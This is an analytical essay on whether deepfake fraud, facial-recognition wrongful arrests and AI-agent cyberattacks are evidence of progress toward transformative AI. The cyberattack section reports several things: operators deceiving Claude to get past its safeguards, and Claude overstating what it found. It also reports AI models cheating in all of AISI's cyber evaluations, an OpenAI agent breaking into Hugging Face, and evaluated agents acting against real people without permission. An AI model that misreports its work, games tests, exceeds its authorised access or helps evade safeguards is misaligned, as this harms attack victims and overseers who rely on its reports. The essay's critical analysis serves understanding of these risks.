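Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 adults, so it could count scams that were never reported. It estimates that scams cost Americans at least $68 billion in 2025. Gallup counted a case only if someone had been deceived into losing money, which excludes most identity theft and all failed attempts. Only 13% of the scams had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement.

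In Gallup's survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, according to the respondents. About a tenth of the sample reported a scam in their household, so the 12% represents roughly 60 cases. It is also a share of scams rather than of money, so multiplying it by $68 billion to estimate AI losses at about $8 billion assumes that scams with AI cost the same on average as other scams, which Gallup did not establish.

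The FBI and Gallup figures depend on victims noticing that AI was used, which becomes harder as AI improves. Farid cites a study in which people took a cloned voice for the real person's 80% of the time and recognised a synthetic voice as synthetic only 60% of the time. The share of victims who mention AI could fall because the fakes got better, or equally could rise because the news taught people to suspect AI whenever something sounded odd.

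Javelin's report puts AI "at the center" of the changes in fraud and scam losses, even though scam losses fell by nearly half. If commentators can attribute both a 27% rise and a 45% fall to better AI, no one could have predicted either change from better AI, and neither is much evidence of it.

### From a blog post to a "study"

The *Guardian*'s February 2026 headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale came from a roundup on the AIID's blog. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Daniel Atherton (2026) described 108 entries that the database had added over three months. He identified impersonation for profit as the largest group and called deepfakes "the front end of an industrial fraud stack". He did not estimate how much fraud involves deepfakes or how fast such fraud is growing, and he noted that earlier roundups had shown the same pattern.

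Judging by their titles, only about a quarter of the 108 entries concern criminals using deepfakes or cloned voices to take people's money. Others concern a robotaxi that ran over a cat and a security system that mistook a clarinet for a gun. About 40% have dates before November 2025, when the three months began, including one about a deepfake from an Indian election in 2020.

Later coverage omitted these qualifications. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) reported that a study by the database had found deepfake fraud was no longer a small-scale problem. Steven Tallant, who runs a company that sells software for signing contracts remotely, warned businesses about deepfake fraud in a column titled *The era of 'seeing is believing' is over*. He cited a "recent report" and "108 new issues from November 2025 to January 2026 alone", which he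 thought were probably a small fraction of the total. He treated additions to the database as new events, and included the cat and the clarinet in a wave of fraud.

The News International's *Deepfake fraud goes industrial* reported that UK consumers had lost £9.4 billion "to AI scam" in the nine months to November 2025, but this was an estimate of losses to fraud of all kinds. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, put payment fraud for the whole of 2025 at £1.28 billion, according to IBTimes UK. That is less than a seventh of the losses attributed to AI, and it also includes fraud that involved no AI. The same IBTimes UK article misdated the Arup theft to "earlier this year", when it was about two years old.

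These articles all drew on one blog post, and the national loss estimate they cited was about something other than AI fraud. Someone who read them all might think that a study, an industry report and the loss estimate had separately found a sharp rise in AI fraud. Repeated news stories are not independent observations, just as 300 scams that follow from a single piece of software are not.

### A break in March 2022, then a flat line

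The most careful attempt to find a trend is the deepfake half of the study by Abraham and colleagues. They took 296 deepfake incidents that the AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025 and tried to remove the effects of exposure and media attention.

Attention was easier to approximate than exposure, since Google publishes how often people search for "deepfake". For exposure, they used GitHub, a website where programmers share code and award stars to projects they like. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months because they assumed that people gradually stop using old software. A statistical model then predicted the number of incidents each month from the searches and the stars. They used the difference between the recorded and predicted numbers as their risk signal.

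For five years the signal was below its long-run average. In March 2022 it rose abruptly, then stayed nearly flat at about 0.43 standard deviations above average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm became permanent. They attribute the timing to the mainstream release of two convincing face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

This explanation appears to be wrong, because both programs seem to date from the middle of 2023, more than a year after the break they are supposed to have caused. Their release would fit the raw number of incidents much better, since that number stayed near zero throughout 2022 and surged in 2023.

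The break might partly be a product of the method. Stars lose weight as they age, so measured exposure can shrink while people keep using the same programs. A handful of incidents will then look like a rise in risk. Abraham and colleagues got the same pattern with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but those settings make old stars lose weight even faster. There were also so few incidents in 2022 that a small number could move the signal. A real change may still have happened around then, but the series does not show what it was.

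The number of deepfake incidents kept growing after March 2022, roughly in line with what the popularity of the tools and public attention would predict. The flat line shows the difference between the actual number of incidents and that prediction.

That remainder is the part that matters for the milestone claim. If better models had made each available tool more harmful, incidents should have grown faster than the tools' popularity, and the signal should have kept rising. It did not, even though the technology improved so much over the same period that the researcher Siwei Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, judged voice cloning to have crossed the "indistinguishable threshold".

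This is suggestive evidence at best. Stars on eight free projects do not capture criminals who pay for a commercial voice-cloning service. The correction for attention may also remove some real growth, because a wave of deepfakes makes people search for the word. Abraham and colleagues varied several settings of their model and the trend stayed flat, but those tests could not show whether stars are a good measure of exposure.

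### Good enough to fool someone

Harm per tool may level off even as models keep improving. Atherton observes that a fake has to be only "plausible enough, for long enough" to get somebody to act. On a phone call, background noise and the victim's fear make flaws in a cloned voice harder to notice. Once the voice passes as the right person, making it more lifelike adds little to the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal makes 1,000 calls. One person pays if the cloned voice sounds robotic, 20 pay if it is passable, and 22 pay if it is perfect, because the other 978 hang up, have no money or phone the person being impersonated. Going from robotic to passable multiplies the harm by 20, while going from passable to perfect adds only 10%, even if the second improvement was the greater technical achievement.

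Fraud with deepfakes and cloned voices is evidence about AI capability mainly while the tools are becoming good enough to fool people. Before then there is almost no such fraud, and afterwards the number of victims depends on how many criminals use the tools, whom they target and how well banks check payments. Once the tools are that good, next year's frauds are about equally likely whether AI stalls or advances quickly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For the same reason, a plateau in deepfake harm would give sceptics no reason to think AI had stopped improving.

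Controls can matter more than models at that stage. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk signal fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a deepfake policy in August 2020, but that later measures such as the EU's AI Act did not reduce it. They suggest that a platform can block the spread of fakes, while a law cannot easily reach anonymous users of free software. The idea is sensible, but their evidence is thin because there were hardly any recorded incidents in 2020 for TikTok to prevent.

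A defender of the milestone claim could reply that there are many thresholds. A voice on the phone was convincing enough for fraud in 2020, and a room full of fake executives was convincing enough in 2024. A later system might run an entire romance scam without human help. Each new type of fraud would then mark a step in capability, even if that type later levels off. This argument is better than pointing to rising totals because it relies only on the first convincing example of each type. But it needs reliable evidence of what the AI did in those examples, which can be hard to get, as the 2020 theft shows. Even with that evidence, the examples would be a record of progress in impersonation specifically.

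### The same deception without AI

Even a new type of fraud is weak evidence of AI progress if criminals could have committed it without AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined whether political deepfakes needed AI in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using cases collected by WIRED magazine. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

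This supports the view that the deceptions were possible without AI, though it applies only partly to fraud. A voice actor can imitate a politician whom millions have heard on television, but the manager in the 2020 case knew the director personally, and a mimic would have needed recordings and practice. An actor could also become a witness. The Arup call would have been even harder to stage without AI, because the fraudsters needed to imitate several executives' faces.

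The cost of impersonating a voice matters more here than the difficulty. A thief who expects to take $25 million can afford a few hundred dollars for an actor, so AI may have done little to make the largest voice frauds feasible. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500. At that level, hiring an actor for each victim would use up most of the takings, so a nearly free voice clone might make the crime worthwhile. In one AIID entry from January 2026, a play school owner in India lost about $1,080 to a suspected voice clone.

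If AI mostly adds small frauds, its effect is concentrated where official statistics are least complete. Gallup found that victims reported only 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Thousands of small cloned-voice scams could therefore leave federal loss totals almost unchanged.

### Cheaper tools as technical progress

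The threshold argument may seem to dismiss too much, since falling costs and skill requirements are technical progress. A program that does the same job with less data is a better program. Farid told the Senate that putting someone into a fake sexual image used to take thousands of photographs of them and now takes one, and that 30 seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice. The FBI likewise says that people have manipulated audio and video for decades, and that the wide availability of good tools is new.

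The reply is right about progress, because lower prices can increase a harm even after better quality no longer does. A growing number of small frauds might therefore reflect improvements in AI other than realism. But cryptocurrency payments and targeted advertising also make fraud cheaper, and the loss figures do not separate their effects from AI's. The price of a cloned voice, or the seconds of recorded speech needed to make one, measures progress in voice cloning more directly.

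Falling costs would be stronger evidence if AI began to replace the people who carry out the scams. In one of Karnofsky's routes to transformative AI, systems can do most jobs at about the cost of hiring people, and the scam compounds of Southeast Asia depend on workers to talk to victims all day. The FBI still described cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 as relying on their forced labour. If the gangs replaced these workers with software and took in as much money as before, that would be real evidence that AI can do a human job, although the job is a narrow one and the gangs are unlikely to publish the figures.

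## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors

Facial recognition has helped put people in jail by misidentifying them, unlike voice-cloning fraud, which works only if the cloned voice sounds right. Wrongful arrests come first in the list of existing dangers that opens *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American essay by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender. But it is hard to see how a harm caused by an AI system's failure could mark a step towards systems that transform society.

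### The arrest of Robert Williams

The first US case to become public was the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Most of the details below come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, filed in his lawsuit. The complaint gives one side's account, and the case ended in a settlement, but Detroit's police chief at the time had publicly conceded some of its main points.

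In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, wearing a baseball cap and mostly facing away from the cameras, though a salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The Detroit police did nothing for five months. Then a detective took a still from the footage and had the Michigan State Police run it through facial recognition.

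Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photos in a database, and lists the most similar photos. It can return similar faces even if the person in the picture isn't in the database. In this case it returned an expired driver's licence photo of Williams, who was innocent. The search had not picked out a newer photo of Williams that the state also held, which was already a clue that the match was weak.

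The report that came back carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give police probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It included no confidence score or other possible matches, and the Detroit police did not ask for either.

Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May 2019, could not get anyone who had been in the store to look at a photo lineup. He showed six photos to a security contractor who had seen only the same poor footage. She knew that facial recognition had produced a match. With Bussa standing nearby, she compared the photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

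Bussa requested a warrant the same day. He called the search result a "hit" and left out the blurred image, the expired photo and the fact that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. A sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request, prosecutors authorised it and a magistrate issued the warrant. Nobody checked where Williams had been during the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

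Officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and the Detroit police later called their own work "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

The lineup added almost no evidence to the facial recognition search. The software had already selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor's choice mostly confirmed that resemblance. The police chief, James Craig, guessed that the technology on its own would misidentify people 96% of the time, which would leave a 4% chance that a lead was right. If the contractor would have picked a lookalike as readily as the real thief, her choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 4%.

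### Fifteen known cases and an unknown total

This kind of lineup contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. They list 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after false matches between February 2019 and August 2025, with one to three arrests each year.

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors by June 2026. The count includes Jalil Richardson, who spent 86 days in jail over the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a different figure, at least nine documented cases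 as of March 2026.

These counts cannot be turned into an error rate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether the problem was growing, but labelled it unclassifiable. They found a total of about 60,000 searches, which covers only seven federal agencies up to April 2023. State and local police carry out most searches, and nobody systematically compiles their numbers. The known arrests mostly followed investigations by local police, whose searches are not in that total, so dividing the arrests by 60,000 would be meaningless. Not every search leads to an arrest, either. Calculating an error rate would require the number of people police arrested after a match, which no public source gives.

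The number of wrongful arrests is just as uncertain. A *Washington Post* investigation listed in the AI Incident Database found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after facial recognition connected them to a crime. Many never learned that police had used the software, because they seldom disclose it.

Officers arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in January 2025 over a bad cheque in Kentucky, but he is not on Yu and Wessler's list. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective in his case wrote only that he had found Osorio's photo using investigative tools. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail in 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had told police in two counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler added her to their list five years after her arrest.

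Many of the known victims also had unusually good alibis. Osorio was at work in Nebraska when someone presented the cheque. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Angela Lipps, whom police accused of bank theft in North Dakota, was living about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. An innocent person who lived near the crime and had spent the evening alone would find it much harder to prove the match wrong, and might never appear on any list of wrongful arrests.

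The number of known wrongful arrests hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, while AI improved enormously, so anyone who used these arrests to measure AI progress would have missed nearly all of it. The steady count also doesn't show that the danger stayed the same, because many cases are likely hidden. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition rose from 20% in 2020 to 32% in 2025. The later figure is an extrapolation, with a range of 25% to 56%.

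### Systems that never did what their makers claimed

Debates about dangerous AI usually assume that the AI works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) calls this the functionality assumption and argues that critics make it as often as salespeople do. For instance, people who feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica could steer voters by personality type were believing its advertising. Its product was barely better than chance at assigning the right personality scores.

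Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible, such as inferring from a person's face whether they are a criminal.
- Engineers make mistakes in design, data or testing, or leave out safeguards such as a working appeals process.
- Systems fail after release when conditions differ from those their designers planned for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
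- Sellers misdescribe their products. Amazon promoted its face-matching software to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said after criticism that police should use 95% or 99%. At the default setting, the ACLU found that it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots.

Crude technology can cause grave harm. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, MIDAS, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, over a thousand times the number of known wrongful arrests from facial recognition. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

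Such failures can happen with very little technology. In 2011 Idaho tried to use a formula based on past records to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The state had to discard two thirds of the records because of errors, and it used the rest. People then reported sudden, drastic cuts to their support. The officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. Raji and colleagues note that some benefit systems of this kind use no machine learning.

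Raji and colleagues' 283 cases can't show how much of AI's harm comes from failure, because the researchers deliberately selected failures. Malicious use, the most common failure in Li and colleagues' generative AI cases, usually requires a tool that works. Part of Raji and colleagues' 2022 argument has also become less convincing. They called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" because those fears assumed that the industry could get its systems to carry out clearly stated objectives. AI agents now complete programming tasks that take people many hours. Still, Raji and colleagues were right that a harm doesn't prove that the system behind it works.

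### Failure as evidence about capability

The Williams arrest is almost no evidence of progress toward transformative AI, because police could have bought the same software and misused it in the same way even if transformative AI were a century away. A false match is, if anything, slight evidence that the software that produced it is less capable, but it is almost no evidence about what the best AI systems can do.

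Buyers sometimes adopt facial recognition even when it performs badly. New York's transit authority continued a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, according to Raji and colleagues. The arrests therefore do not show that facial recognition had become fairly good, even though a defender of the milestone claim might argue that police would not rely on a useless tool.

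AI did make a new kind of mistake possible. Before facial recognition, a detective could not compare a blurry photo with millions of faces in other states, and police have used this ability to arrest people who had never been near the crime. But police already had the ability in 2019, and each later arrest adds little evidence about it beyond what the first ones provided.

Harms caused by a technology's failures should also become rarer per use as the technology improves, and facial recognition has improved in at least one respect. Most algorithms have shown demographic bias in US government tests, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

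The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the wrongful arrest of a Jacksonville supermarket manager it calls Nick. A stranger had taken photos of Nick from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer who was posing as a child. The software correctly identified Nick, so better matching would not have helped him. Officers arrested him without establishing who had sent the photos, and the case cost his family $45,000 before prosecutors dropped it.

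### Over-reliance

Nick's case suggests that these arrests are better read as evidence of how readily institutions let software make decisions for them. The officers had plenty of warnings. The report on Williams carried one in capital letters, and the police departments in Florence, Kentucky, and West Fargo, North Dakota, both had policies against relying on a match alone. The ACLU (2024), commenting on a presidential order about policing, argued that human review often makes errors worse because people tend to trust a computer's output.

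A numerical score can add to trust in a facial recognition match. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the software found a 93% match between Robert Dillon and a man who had tried to lure a child from a McDonald's. The score describes how similar the software found the two images, not the probability that Dillon was the man. One of the images was a photo an officer had taken of a screen with his phone. Licence plate readers had not detected Dillon's cars in the area, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer left this out of his warrant application.

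Some of this is bad policing, which is much older than facial recognition. The known cases also make blind trust in a match look more common than it is, because a detective who checks an alibi and drops the lead doesn't end up in a lawsuit. The Las Vegas figure is more informative because it covers all of a year's searches, not just the ones that ended badly. It suggests careless use was routine in at least one large department.

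If over-reliance is common, it counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly where errors could do serious harm. Some police departments used facial recognition software to decide whom to jail before it was reliable. This is some evidence of how institutions might treat more powerful AI, but very little evidence of when such AI will arrive.

Over-reliance could matter more as systems improve. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that confusion about what general-purpose AI can do leads people to rely on it too much. People also have less reason to check a system that is usually right. In a hypothetical example, a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 90% of the errors, so harm follows in 1% of cases. If a better system is wrong in only 2% of cases but people stop checking, harm follows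 in 2%. People would probably also give the better system more important decisions. It is unclear whether checking declines this much, and the arrests don't settle the question because officers skipped the checks even when the software was poor.

Institutions can reduce over-reliance without waiting for better software. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* describes a 2024 settlement with Williams that bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a match, or on a lineup that directly follows one. The city's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

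Courts have been less consistent. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested when she was eight months pregnant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. In November 2026 a judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

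## Cyberattacks carried out by AI agents

Of the harms people cite as milestones, cyberattacks run mainly by AI make the strongest case for progress toward transformative AI. Such attacks were unknown before 2025. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network has to complete dozens of steps correctly in a row, often while people are trying to keep it out. Facial recognition, by comparison, can put an innocent person in jail through a single mistaken match.

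### From help with code to attacks without a human

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, security researchers expected criminals to use chatbots, but Mengesha and colleagues found little concrete evidence of this before early 2024. Later that year OpenAI and Google, which look for misuse of their own models, reported that attackers were using them to write deceptive emails and debug code. The models mostly saved the attackers time, and people still ran the attacks.

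AI's role in cyberattacks grew in 2025. In a case that Anthropic identified in June, an attacker used its model Claude during break-ins, but humans directed the work throughout. In September the company detected a campaign with less human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

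It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. At one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the effort and does not measure the quality of the work. Anthropic inferred it partly from the pace and volume of requests. Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

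A year later, somebody seems to have got past that obstacle. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. These are probably easier targets than a government agency, and an attacker who goes after many ordinary websites can tolerate far more failures than a spy who wants one agency's files.

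Computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s by repeating steps programmed in advance. An AI agent can also work out what to do in a network that nobody has described to it.

By late 2026, attackers were widely using AI agents. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had dealt with attacks by AI agents on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The attackers used ready-made software that takes a goal in ordinary words and hands the work to AI agents. The FBI says one such program, Artex, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Canadian officials saw cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's systems less than three hours after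 choosing it. In December, Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wanted defenders to contain attacks automatically and require human approval for payments.

The most prominent cases are also the least clear. The *New York Times* reported in December that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex against several government agencies. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. But Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says that the breached CIA system was unclassified, and that the *New York Times* report linked Artex to suspected intrusions at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The FBI's public alert about Artex did not mention a connection to any of these breaches, and China denies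 involvement. Several other US departments disclosed breaches in the same weeks, but the timing doesn't establish that AI was involved in each of them.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and asks models to take them over. Taking over one of these networks, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

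That network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route through it. AISI then spent five months building a much harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On December 1, AISI announced that two models had solved it, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table combines figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

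| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The last row works out at about $11 an hour, far less than a skilled security tester earns.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, although they still had no login details. Unlike most company networks, this one had no cloud services or real users.

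Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he also said it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI regards its results as a minimum, since the same models might do better with a larger budget or human help.

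The jump from no successes to all successes between one model and the next is partly due to the length of the task, because a modest gain in reliability at each step compounds over many steps. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps, has one try at each, and succeeds at each with the same probability. At 90% per step it finishes about 3% of the time, and at 99% it finishes about 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, so this is only a rough picture.

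Graded tests show a less dramatic change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not match what models find difficult. The gains are large, but the older model could already solve some challenges at all three lower levels. A new type of attack can appear suddenly even if the ability behind it grew gradually.

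### What makes one harm more informative than another

A cyberattack carried out mostly by AI is much better evidence of AI progress than cloned-voice fraud is, because until recently no AI could do that much of an attack. Cloned-voice fraud is weak evidence because criminals have other ways to impersonate people.

An agent inside a network has to keep track of what it has learned for hours or days and recover from its mistakes, whereas a cloned voice has to fool a frightened person for only one phone call. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level security tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. So the 2025 espionage campaign would have been close to impossible with the models of 2023, and it is strong evidence against the view that AI can only answer questions and cannot carry out long tasks.

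The skills involved are also general. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that the ability to attack networks increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, rather than from training for it. A model that gets much better at breaking into networks has probably also improved at a good deal of ordinary computer work, whereas voice cloning can improve without AI getting better at anything else.

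Intrusion also has no obvious ceiling like the one on deepfake harm, because some networks are better protected than others and owners keep improving their defenses. Better attackers can reach targets that were previously out of reach, so the hardest targets remain informative about attackers' abilities after the easy ones have been breached.

These attacks are also easier to assess as evidence because someone can find out what the AI did, which remains unclear for the $35 million theft of 2020. Anthropic could examine its records of what Claude had been asked to do, and researchers can give a model the same kind of task in a laboratory.

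This does not apply to every attack that involves AI. A criminal who has a chatbot polish an email is using an ability that chatbots have had for years. Mengesha and colleagues counted an attack as "AI-enabled" if AI was used in any way to support it, and concluded that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector probably qualify. That definition is sensible for a bank assessing its risks, but a count based on it would be weak evidence of what AI can do.

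The number of attacks is also a poor guide to AI progress, because attacks that use the same program are not independent evidence of it, just as scams that use the same voice-cloning software are not. Gulf News reports that Artex is open source and that researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet by early November.

### What an attack adds to a test

Tests mostly showed these capabilities before the attacks happened. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it said that its evaluations had already shown AI's cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Mythos Preview took over AISI's small network seven months before Google announced the attack carried out without a human. Anyone who had followed the tests should have expected attacks like these and changed their view of AI's capability only a little when they happened.

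OpenAI also assesses models' cyber risk before attacks occur. It rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if, among other things, the model could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule this out.

Another advantage of controlled tests is that they record failures, whereas attackers do not publish which models failed. The success of GPT-5.6 Sol's successors on Zero Energy is informative largely because we know that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

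But tests can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, and it has also found that limits on computing power change how capable a model appears. A model might pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, whereas a spy who uses a model to steal a government agency's files has succeeded regardless of how the model did it.

Real attackers also have to get past defenses. In the 2025 campaign, Claude's safeguards were on, and the operators had to deceive the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic was looking for misuse and eventually banned the accounts. The targets included major technology companies, which presumably had their own security staff. The Zero Energy simulation had none of these obstacles. A few successes against about 30 such targets therefore provide evidence about attacks on defended systems that 23 successes out of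 23 in the simulation cannot, even though the simulation used far stronger models. Mathur quotes AISI making a similar point, that an attacker would still have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders.

Laboratory tests can show that an attack is possible, but they also can't show whether anyone will think it worth the effort. The espionage group evidently thought so, even though it had to check Claude's false claims. The spread of Artex suggests that many people with less skill and money now think so too. Such evidence of motive may matter more than another test result to people who protect hospitals or power companies.

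Two incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. In the summer an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though Otto notes that it did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. These incidents are evidence of how well developers and testers control their agents. They mainly confirm the capabilities that the tests were measuring.

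### Old methods at higher speed

Verizon, the US telecoms company, concluded in the 2026 edition of its yearly study of data breaches that AI's main effect was to automate and scale up methods that security experts already knew. This is a reason not to read too much into AI attacks. The study used Anthropic's records of 793 people or groups who had broken Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Verizon reached its conclusion even though, as Mengesha and colleagues summarise it, the typical offender had sought help with about 15 distinct techniques, and a few with 40 or 50.

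Verizon's breach data stop in October 2025, before nearly all the agent attacks described above, but its conclusion seems to have held up fairly well. According to Greig, CISA said in its advisory that the new tools let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their tactics. There may be exceptions. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used a similar tool, Cairn, to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. The models in the Zero Energy test also devised techniques of their own.

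This finding is a good reason to doubt that AI has created a new kind of threat. It also means that the marginal risk (the harm AI adds beyond what attackers could do with existing tools) is limited, because some of the same break-ins would have happened without AI.

The objection that AI agents invent nothing new is weaker against the milestone claim. Machines transformed the textile industry by doing familiar work faster and more cheaply, and one of Karnofsky's routes to transformative AI involves AI doing existing jobs. An agent that does a skilled intruder's routine work for $11 an hour is relevant to that route even if it never invents anything.

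The harder problem with using attacks as milestones is that nobody can measure the trend. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled data breaches were increasing at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. In Verizon's figures, confirmed breaches across the whole financial sector rose about 40% in a year, from 927 to 1,300, while breaches at firms known to be that large fell 57%, from 117 to 50. But in both years Verizon did not know the size of the firm in about 70% of breaches, and the organisations contributing data change from year to year. No source separated breaches by how much AI had contributed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left the trend unclassified, which seems right.

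More recently, firms that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, as Greig reports. Google counted 22 software flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the makers knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI probably explains part of these increases, but neither figure measures its contribution.

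The volume of attempts can also give the wrong impression. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for two flaws appeared within days of the flaws' disclosure in October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Google's analysts add that the new automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. Investigators may therefore notice AI's involvement more often than a careful human's.

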